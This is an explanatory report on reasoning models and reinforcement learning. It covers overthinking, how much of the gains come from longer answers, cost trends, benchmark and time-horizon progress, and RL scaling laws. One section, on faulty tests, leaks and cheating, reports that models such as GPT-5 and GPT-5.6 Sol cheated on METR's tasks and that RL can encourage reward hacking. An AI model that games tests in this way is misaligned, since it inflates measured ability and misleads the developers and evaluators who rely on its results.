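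The best reasoning length depends on the problem. According to *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), the best budget on MATH-500, a selection of 500 competition problems, rose from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level to 7,500 for the hardest. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports no further gain beyond 256 tokens on the same problems, so these figures depend on the model and method. In its tests on the much harder AIME, a large share of attempts never settled on an answer, whatever the budget.

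Stronger models seem better at matching effort to difficulty. *TuringSpace* (2026) covers 125 interactive puzzles like those websites use to tell people from programs. Of the four models tested with increased reasoning effort, only some improved. In a comparison of ten models, the stronger ones spent a larger share of their thinking on the hardest puzzles, though they did not think more overall.

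### When longer reasoning goes wrong

Many studies have found that very long chains of thought are more likely to end in wrong answers. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorts DeepSeek-R1's answers to MATH-500 problems into ten equal groups by length. Accuracy peaks at 93% in the third and fourth groups and falls to 44% in the longest. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, accuracy in the longest group is still 84%, only a few points below the peak.

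Harder problems produce longer chains of reasoning, so lower accuracy among DeepSeek-R1's longer chains does not by itself show that the model abandons right answers as it keeps reasoning. Zhou and colleagues give an example with four chains, three of which have the right answer. If two of those three finish, only one of the two still running is right, so accuracy among unfinished chains drops from 75% to 50% even though no answer has changed.

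They separated the two effects by following the same chains over time. For a model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy among unfinished chains fell by 4.4 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The chains that kept running improved by 20.0 points, but the average lost 24.4 points because other chains, mostly with right answers, finished and were no longer counted. In tests on six models, this loss of finished chains explained every decline.

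Models sometimes lose a right answer when they keep reasoning. Zhou and colleagues took 379 places where the 1.5-billion-parameter model had the right answer and let it continue four times from each. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, but at 348 of these places all four continuations kept the right answer. Even a perfect stopping rule, which would need to know the correct answers, would have raised the overall score by only about two points.

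These models had at most 8 billion parameters and were tested only on mathematics problems, but *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reports broadly similar results for six models with up to 32 billion. On average, 64% of the thinking tokens came after the point of highest measured accuracy. Most later steps left accuracy unchanged, so on ordinary problems overthinking mainly wastes compute. Among the steps that did change accuracy, losses became more common relative to gains.

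Longer reasoning does more harm when a question contains distracting material. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks to expose this weakness. One task is to count the fruits in a prompt that lists an apple and an orange alongside irrelevant statements about probability or snippets of Python code. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, was almost always right with little or no reasoning. With longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to 85–90% when the distractors were mathematical and to about 80% when they were code.

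They also sampled five answers to each question and sorted them by length. With five mathematical distractors, 70% of DeepSeek-R1's shortest answers were right, compared with 30% of its longest. The difficulty of the questions can't explain this, because each question contributed one answer to every length group. But long answers may result from confusion as well as cause it, and DeepSeek-R1 did not get worse when the researchers gave it a larger budget. With a larger budget, OpenAI's o3 held steady on the mathematical version and improved on the code version. None of the models showed this decline on standard arithmetic tests.

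### How much of the gain comes from length

Ord argues that most of the gain from the first reasoning models came from longer answers, and a minority from better reasoning at equal length. Unlike better reasoning at equal length, longer answers add to a developer's costs on every question.

His data came from Epoch AI, which had compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its likely starting point. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on and off, and attributes roughly half of the gain to training and half to longer thinking. But even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the share attributed to training included some of the effect of length.

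Ord removed this effect in three steps:

1. He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different thinking budgets against the number of tokens, on a logarithmic scale, and fitted a straight line.
2. He read off the score that the line predicts for an answer as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.
3. He counted the gap between that score and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's actual score as the gain from training, and the rest of the improvement as the gain from length.

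| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

This is a single pair of models from one company, and nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet differs from its predecessor in other ways. If it does, that would probably strengthen Ord's conclusion, because part of the gain at equal length would come from something other than RL. The straight line is an approximation, since scores can't rise above 100%, but Ord also tried S-shaped curves and still found that length contributed more.

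A more basic difficulty is that the gain depends on training and length in combination. Ord accepts that RL made the longer answers useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet might have gained little from writing 30 times as much, so comparing the two models at that length could well show that most of the gain came from training. Ord's figures are a good guide to how much of the gain needs extra compute at every use, but they don't show how much would exist without RL.

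Ryan Greenblatt raises another objection in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. Models now take on longer tasks, which need more tokens, just as they need more hours from a person. Suppose a model does a job for $5 that would cost $50 if a person did it, and later does a $500 job for $50. The cost per job has grown tenfold, but it is still a tenth of what a person would cost. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, though he illustrates the point with invented data. The objection doesn't affect the table above, because both models attempted the same problems. It does bear on Ord's wider concern that AI agents are becoming too expensive. Ord acknowledges in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) that he had only weak and noisy evidence for that concern.

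### Whether the extra cost lasts

Epoch AI agrees with Ord that RL helps largely by making longer outputs useful, but doubts that the extra cost will last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, but the total cost fell to about a third in eight months, equivalent to a fivefold fall per year.

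Developers contribute to such reductions by training smaller models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones, writing faster software and buying chips that do more computation per dollar. They also train models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. At the tenfold rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

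The trend may not continue at this pace, because very small models may never be good enough for complex work. Epoch AI also warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be less reliable than their test scores suggest, so the true fall in cost may be slower. A lower price for existing abilities also doesn't make the best new results cheap. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also finds that the price of a given test score falls five- to tenfold a year, but that much of the progress in top scores has required more expensive models.

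### Shorter reasoning and the cost per task

Developers can reduce costs during RL by rewarding long reasoning less. Microsoft AI did this for MAI-Thinking-1, and Meta penalised thinking time when it trained Muse Spark. On the AIME and some other tests, Muse Spark first improved by thinking longer. The penalty then led it to solve problems with far fewer tokens, which Meta calls thought compression. After that, its reasoning grew longer again and its results improved further.

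Developers can also shorten reasoning without further training. In one experiment in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), software made words typical of overthinking less likely in the output of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model's average output fell from 11,200 tokens to 10,100, and its average accuracy rose from 48.5% to 50.7%. Stopping early has worked less well. Zhou and colleagues tried 44 stopping rules and settings on their smallest model, and none improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. A hypothetical perfect rule would have saved 39% of the tokens.

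Newer models can score higher in less time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, taking about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. The times come from OpenAI's own simulations.

Artificial Analysis (2026) measured the cost per task of its Intelligence Index in September 2026. Astra cost $3.26 per task at maximum effort and wrote about 27,000 tokens. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had the same score, cost $7.63. Astra scored six points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol and used fewer tokens, but it cost about 60% more per task because OpenAI charged more for each token. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of newer versions from both companies, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

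## What the gains have been

Measuring what reasoning training adds requires comparing two models that differ in little else. The cleanest examples come from open developers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for instance, improved on its base model through RL alone. The big commercial developers publish no such comparisons for their best models, so outsiders have to compare finished products.

### GPT-4o and o1

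The usual comparison is between OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI most likely used less than 20% more compute to train o1 than GPT-4o. Two early versions of GPT-4o score about 49% on both GPQA Diamond and the hardest level of MATH, and o1 does far better on both. OpenAI reports a score of 77.3% for o1 on GPQA Diamond.

Epoch AI converted the gap into a compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which OpenAI would have had to multiply GPT-4o's pretraining compute to match o1's score without reasoning training. The estimate takes three steps:

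1. Collect the training compute and test scores of a family of ordinary models, here OpenAI's GPT series, and fit an S-shaped curve that predicts the score from the compute.
2. Find the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score.
3. Divide that by the compute used for the ordinary model.

If an ordinary model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP scores 50%, its reasoning version scores 75%, and ordinary models would need 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach 75%, the gain is ninefold. Epoch AI found roughly this gain for GPT-4o and o1 on GPQA Diamond. Other pairs of models and two mathematics tests gave gains of between 1 and 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10.

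A ninefold gain matters to a developer that is short of text. On this test, reasoning training had about the same effect as tripling both the model's size and its training text. There isn't enough text for a pretraining run that would match the largest gains.

The estimate reflects every difference between the two models, including o1's longer answers, whose effect Ord tried to isolate. It may also understate how much extra compute would be needed to match o1, because newer GPT models improved partly through better methods, but the curve counts all of that improvement as the effect of compute. Epoch AI also had few data points and had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. The gain is probably large on these tests, but the factor of ten is only a rough guide. The gain also varies by test. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much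 on a practice version of the AIME as on GPQA Diamond.

### FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3

The best scores have risen much further since o1. Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath:

| Date | Model | Score on Tier 4 | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6% | original |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original |
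| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | corrected |

The first score comes from Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a forecasting market that opened on the day Epoch AI announced the test. The last comes from LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which takes it from Epoch AI's data. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro could search the web and run code, so these scores measure a model with tools.

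OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, with solutions. If its models had trained on those 28, they should do better on them than on the 20 that Epoch AI withholds. In Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro did worse on OpenAI's 28, solving 25% of them and 55% of the other 20. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the results show no sign that the model trained on the problems.

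The scores of 38% and 97.6% come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records faults found in two problems in January 2026. In June, Epoch AI published a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems, as part of a revision that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A model could lose the point for a correct answer to a faulty problem, so the corrections may have raised scores, but they can't explain the whole increase. If 42% of the old Tier 4 problems were faulty and GPT-5.4 Pro got no credit for any of them, it would still have solved only about 65% of the sound ones (18 of 28).

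Repeated attempts would not have closed the gap either. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports running GPT-5 on the benchmark 32 times and estimates that, with more runs, the share of problems it solved at least once would level off below 50%. The combined share for all the models then available would probably have stayed below 70%, even with unlimited runs.

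Researchers are now testing AI systems on problems that nobody has solved. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, chose 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem. The systems had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%.

Progress on the games of ARC-AGI-3 was even faster. With ARC Prize's standard software, the best score was 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. OpenAI advertises 99.9% for Astra, but that score comes from software that preserves the model's reasoning between moves, so the standard scores are the right ones to compare over time.

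### How long a task a model can complete

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which a model should succeed half the time. Length here means how long a human expert needs, and the tasks are mostly in software. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these rounded values:

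| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last value is very uncertain, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, and only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) take a person eight hours or more. With so few tasks too hard for the model, METR can't tell how far its ability extends.

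The growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

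Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most leading models of 2023 and 2024 had horizons in the 2 to 30 minute range, so correcting for this makes progress since then look more impressive.

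In November 2026, METR published a new version of its measurements. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested models on tasks relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes far longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement.

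Horizons on test tasks also overstate what models can do at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites such figures to argue that test horizons and forecasts based on them are badly misleading. Performance on tests and at work does differ greatly, but success on OpenAI's longer tasks more than doubled in seven months.

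### Faulty tests, leaks and cheating

In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, choosing ones that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, which is about one in six of all 500 problems. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Because faulty tests lower scores and exposure in training raises them, small differences in score are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

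Leaks can raise test scores substantially. *Has the AGI era really begun?*, a blog post from the company Noze, points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting security flaws, but only 39% on a version rebuilt without previously known flaws. The new problems may also be harder, but the result shows that a perfect score on published material can reveal little about a model's ability.

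Cheating affects METR's horizons even more. METR puts GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at more than 270 hours if it counts attempts in which the model cheated as successes, and at 11.3 hours if it doesn't. The two figures differ by a factor of at least 24, or about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) had already described many cases of cheating by GPT-5. Because RL can encourage reward hacking, some of RL's apparent gain may come from better cheating.

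### Did reasoning models cause the acceleration of 2024?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into a single scale, so that Epoch AI can compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two connected straight lines to the best score over time. In the best fit, the score rises by 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI rounds this to a 90% acceleration, though the growth rate may have risen by as little as 30% or may have tripled.

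OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, five months after the estimated change. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date of the change ends on 19 August, before the release. METR's time horizons match the release date better, with an acceleration of about 40% in October 2024.

The early date may come partly from the method. Because the two lines must meet, they can't represent a sudden jump, and a jump in September can move the estimated change to an earlier date. A second table of scores, from Epoch AI in September 2026, does contain such a jump:

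| Date | Best reasoning model | Best other model |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | – | GPT-4 Turbo, 127.6 |
| June 2024 | – | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini, 136.6 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 132.7 |
| December 2024 | o1, 142.7 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 135.2 |
| February 2025 | o1, 142.7 | GPT-4.5, 137.6 |

o1-mini scored 6.6 points more than any earlier model. The comparison between o1 and GPT-4.5 is also telling. GPT-4.5 came out two months later and probably took more training compute than even GPT-5, but it scored five points less than o1.

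Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this explanation more directly. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to scores on the capabilities index, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics tests. They used only the scores up to a certain date, checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, and repeated this for later dates. Across all three measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures.

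The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, a format that recent RL training has not focused on. This would fit the view that RL mainly improves what developers train for, but the data covered only about a year before reasoning models.

Ordinary models had also begun to improve faster before o1. The best score among them rose only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, then 10 points in the next 11 months. GPT-4 may have been so far ahead of its time that the following year looks unusually slow. According to *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* in The Decoder, no later model has led the index for anywhere near as long.

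Some later non-reasoning models may also have learned from reasoning models. Epoch AI suspects that the non-reasoning version of xAI's Grok 3 did, because it scored so well on the 2025 AIME. But this can't explain the rise from 127.6 to 130.0, which came before any reasoning model was available, though that rise is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Reasoning models are a good explanation for the jump in autumn 2024 and a likely one for much of the growth afterwards, but they may not have started the acceleration.

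Since September 2024 the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which is almost exactly on the faster trend. But Epoch AI treats every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so there is no record of how fast non-reasoning models would have improved since February 2025. The scale also depends on modelling choices. *General capability* compares it to IQ, where a step from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase as one from 115 to 130.

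### Why reinforcement learning can't take all the credit

Around the time RL grew, models also began to write long chains of thought, developers spent more compute on each answer, and pretraining and its data kept improving. Test software also affects scores, and changing it raised Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points. OpenAI credits Astra's abilities to work on pretraining, RL and alignment, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

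Larger training runs were probably not the main cause of AI progress in 2025. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl write in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the year's gains came largely without them. For example, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from about 5% to 25%. RL, better data, longer answers and better tools all remain possible causes.

Tests without a chain of thought help to separate one of these causes. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long a task models can do without writing out any reasoning. GPT-5.5's 50% horizon is about three minutes, and the frontier horizon has doubled roughly every year since 2019. METR's horizons have doubled about every four months in recent years. The comparison is rough because the tasks are different, but it suggests that much of the faster growth depends on models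 being able to reason in writing. It doesn't show how much of that ability came from RL. The no-CoT tests are also running out of hard questions, since *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 tests.

AI systems now also help develop their successors. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI in research accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

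The public can't check that estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index measures easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the improvement. If METR is right, this acceleration needs a different explanation from the 2024 acceleration, since Anthropic already had reasoning models by October 2025. RL may still have contributed indirectly, by making those models better at the programming that AI research requires.

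A developer could settle much of the question by training one base model with and without RL, then testing both versions with the same tools and output limit. Open developers have published similar comparisons for smaller models, but no leading company has done so for its best models.

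## How gains grow with training compute, and what they cost

Developers can forecast the result of a large pretraining run from small ones, because the loss follows a known formula. RL had no comparable formula until October 2025, when Khatri and colleagues published one based on more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, mainly with a model of 8 billion parameters.

### An S-shaped curve

Their formula predicts R(C), the share of held-out problems that the model solves after RL with an amount of compute C:

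R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- R₀ is the share it solves at the start.
- A is the ceiling, the share it would approach with unlimited compute.
- C_mid is the compute at which it has made half of the total gain, A − R₀.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises around that midpoint.

To measure R, Khatri and colleagues set aside 1,000 of about 53,000 mathematics problems. The model attempted each of these 1,000 problems 16 times after every 100 training steps.

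With invented values of R₀ = 20%, A = 80%, C_mid = 1,000 GPU-hours and B = 1, the model solves 20 + 60/(1 + 1) = 50% of the problems after 1,000 GPU-hours and 20 + 60/(1 + 0.25) = 68% after 4,000.

| GPU-hours | Problems solved | Points gained from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 26.7% | – |
| 250 | 32.0% | 5.3 |
| 500 | 40.0% | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 10.0 |
| 2,000 | 60.0% | 10.0 |
| 4,000 | 68.0% | 8.0 |
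| 8,000 | 73.3% | 5.3 |
| 16,000 | 76.5% | 3.1 |
| 32,000 | 78.2% | 1.7 |

From 250 to 4,000 GPU-hours, each doubling of compute adds 8 to 10 points, so the scores form a nearly straight line on a graph with a logarithmic scale for compute. Extending a line through only the results from 500 to 2,000 hours would predict a score of 100% at 32,000 hours, which is 22 points too high.

The start of the curve is even less informative. A second recipe with a ceiling of 50% and a midpoint of 500 hours would score 26.0% after 125 hours, less than a point behind the first. After 8,000 hours, it would score 48% and the first 73%.

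Khatri and colleagues' longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours and levelled off near 65%. They fitted two curves to results from the first half of the run. A power law, the kind of curve used for pretraining, predicted a ceiling of 100%. An S-shaped curve predicted 64.5% and closely matched the second half of the run.

That was a fairly easy test, though. According to the fitted values, the model had already made about 93% of its total gain by the halfway point, so there was little left to predict. The result doesn't show that a developer could stop a run near its midpoint and determine the ceiling.

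### What raises the ceiling

A recipe that learns quickly can still end up behind a slower one. Khatri and colleagues found this when they changed the length of the model's outputs and the number of rollouts in each batch:

| Run | Ceiling | GPU-hours to reach half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, 8 billion parameters | 61.0% | 2,542 |
| Outputs of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 64.5% | 11,272 |
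| Batches of 2,048 instead of 768 | 64.5% | 10,909 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 71.0% | 4,242 |

Ceilings varied by up to 1.5 points across repeats of the same run, so the 3.5-point gains are probably real. But runs with longer outputs or bigger batches each took more than four times as long to reach half of their eventual gain, so a developer who compared the recipes on a small budget would pick one with a lower ceiling. The larger model had the highest ceiling. Its total gain was larger than the smaller model's and it took longer to reach half of it, but it surpassed the smaller model's results with a sixth of the RL compute.

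Several of the choices described earlier also raised the ceiling when the researchers added them to an ordinary recipe, including higher numerical precision in the last layer, the CISPO objective, and leaving out problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time. Other choices, such as how to scale the advantages, whether to penalise length and whether to use PipelineRL, mainly changed how quickly performance approached the ceiling.

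However, this division depends on the rest of the recipe. Once all the best choices were combined, undoing any one of them changed the ceiling by no more than the margin of error. Higher precision, for example, had raised the ceiling by nine points in the weaker recipe but made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in the final one. It mainly helped by preventing instability, which the other choices also reduced.

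The ceiling also applies only to a given model and set of training problems. These runs went through the same 53,000 problems many times. Microsoft AI had more than 5 million for its longest run and reported log-linear gains throughout. Khatri and colleagues did not test whether more or harder problems would raise the ceiling. Their held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems. In runs with small batches, scores on other tests stopped rising while scores on the held-out problems were still improving, so a model may stop improving on other tests sooner than the curve suggests.

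### Muse Spark's straight lines

Few companies publish RL curves for their commercial models, but Meta published them for Muse Spark in April 2026. On the training problems, both pass@1 and pass@16 rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. Accuracy also rose smoothly on problems the model had not trained on.

If Muse Spark's gains follow an S-shaped curve, the straight lines mean training was still on the middle stretch, where the ceiling is hard to estimate. Meta calls the gains predictable, but its announcement includes no fitted formula or forecast for a longer run.

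Meta reported the amount of training for Muse Spark only in steps, not in FLOP or GPU-hours. The compute used per step depends on how much the model writes, and Muse Spark's reasoning grew longer, then shorter, then longer again during training. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta also did not disclose the model's size, architecture, training data or methods. Outsiders therefore can't work out how much compute each gain took or compare the curve with anyone else's.

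### How to divide a budget for RL

Developers also have to decide how to use a given amount of RL compute. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, count compute in rollouts and split it into three factors:

C = problems per update × rollouts per problem × number of updates

Cheng and colleagues compared ways to divide a fixed number of rollouts between more updates and more rollouts per problem. With 32 problems per update, for example, about a million rollouts would allow 4,096 updates with 8 rollouts per problem, or 64 updates with 512. The experiments used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and took about 120,000 GPU-hours.

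Small groups of rollouts gave quick early gains but levelled off sooner than large groups, so the best number of rollouts per problem rose with the budget, up to a point. On easier problems, which the starting model solved 30% to 60% of the time, 512 rollouts worked best at the largest budgets and 2,048 brought no further gain. On hard problems, which it solved at most about 6% of the time, the best number stopped rising sooner.

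More rollouts helped on easier problems by making the model more consistent, and on hard ones by producing rare successes that training could reinforce. The number of problems per update mattered much less, as long as training stayed stable.

Khatri and colleagues found almost no effect when they varied the number of rollouts per problem, but they tried only 8 to 32, at a fixed batch size. An effect may appear only over a wider range.

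*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) also considered model size and the compute used for scoring. A larger model uses more FLOP per token, so the same compute budget allows fewer rollouts and updates. With a simple program scoring the answers, reward was highest when about 72% of the compute went to updating the parameters. With another language model scoring the reasoning, the best share was about 44%, because scoring used up part of the budget.

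These percentages are unlikely to apply to big commercial runs. Wilhelm and Kao used only two rollouts per problem and trained a small set of parameters added to models with at most 7 billion parameters. The best split also changed with the test they used, and they don't propose a general rule. Developers have a rule of thumb for pretraining of about 20 tokens per parameter, but they have no rule as simple for RL yet.

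### Ord's estimate of ten thousand

Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that increasing RL compute improves performance much less than increasing inference compute by the same factor. He starts from OpenAI's two graphs for o1, in which a hundredfold increase in inference compute added about 60 points to the AIME score, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute added only about 33. Because the RL line is roughly half as steep, raising the score from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute, compared with 100 times as much inference compute. The 10,000 figure rounds the RL slope to exactly half, and his unrounded readings give about 4,000.

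He checked the estimate against a later OpenAI graph and against the finished models. The graph shows scores on another version of the AIME during the training of both o1 and o3, rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grows 10,000-fold. Among the finished models, o3 had about ten times as much RL as o1 and reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens. This fits the pattern, because half of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale is a factor of about three (√10). GPT-5 likewise needed about a third of o3's tokens on two tests, but OpenAI hasn't said how much RL it received.

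Ord also compares RL with pretraining. Each new model from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Two earlier studies suggest that a similar gain would take about 1,000 times as much inference compute, or three tenfold increases. Ord assumes that RL needs twice as many tenfold increases, which means a millionfold increase in RL compute. He calls this an educated guess, and the result is very sensitive to the slope. If RL compute were as effective as inference compute, the factor would be 1,000.

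Poor returns hardly mattered at first because RL was such a small part of training. The table shows what each tenfold increase does to the total, taking pretraining compute as 1:

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

The first tenfold increase in RL raises the cost by 9%, while the last multiplies it by more than nine. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability, from scaling RL up another 10 or 100 times, before RL stopped being cheap to scale. After that, he thought most gains from more compute would have to come from longer answers.

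Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the data is too thin for strong conclusions. Ord found a version of the o1 graphs with relative numbers on the compute axes, which confirms the hundredfold range but adds no data points.

Epoch AI also notes that the slope depends on the training method. Khatri and colleagues' recipe gave a line more than twice as steep as GRPO's in their experiments, although these used far less compute than o1 or o3. If OpenAI had since doubled the slope of its RL line, RL compute would be about as effective as inference compute, and Ord's figure of 10,000 would fall to about 100. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while RL was a tiny part of the cost, so some improvement since then is very likely, but its size is unknown because no leading company has published a more recent curve with compute figures.

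One reader of *How well does RL scale*, the online version of Ord's article, raised a different objection, arguing that the two kinds of compute aren't interchangeable because RL can raise the level at which longer reasoning stops helping. Ord agrees that RL makes longer reasoning useful, but replies that users then have to pay for it every time.

### How much information a reward contains

Ord's other argument is about how much a model can learn from each token it processes. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), his essay on the website of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, measures this in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

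In pretraining, every token provides some information. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes about 16 bits. By late pretraining, the model can predict much of the text, so the next token provides only about 3 bits of new information.

In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model has to write a whole rollout to get at most one bit. If p is its chance of success, the information is

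−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A pass-or-fail reward provides at most 1 bit of information per rollout when the model succeeds 50% of the time, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. A rollout of 10,000 tokens therefore provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, and a computer task of a million tokens at most 0.000001. That is about 30,000 to 3 million times less information per token than late pretraining provides. Ord estimates that the overall reduction is a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000 and expects it to grow as developers train models on longer tasks.

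DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts provided at most 5.3 million bits of information, less than a megabyte. At 3 bits per token, pretraining gets that much from 1.8 million tokens, or roughly a dozen novels. Yet the rollouts raised the model's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%, a gain that pretraining on a dozen more novels would not have produced.

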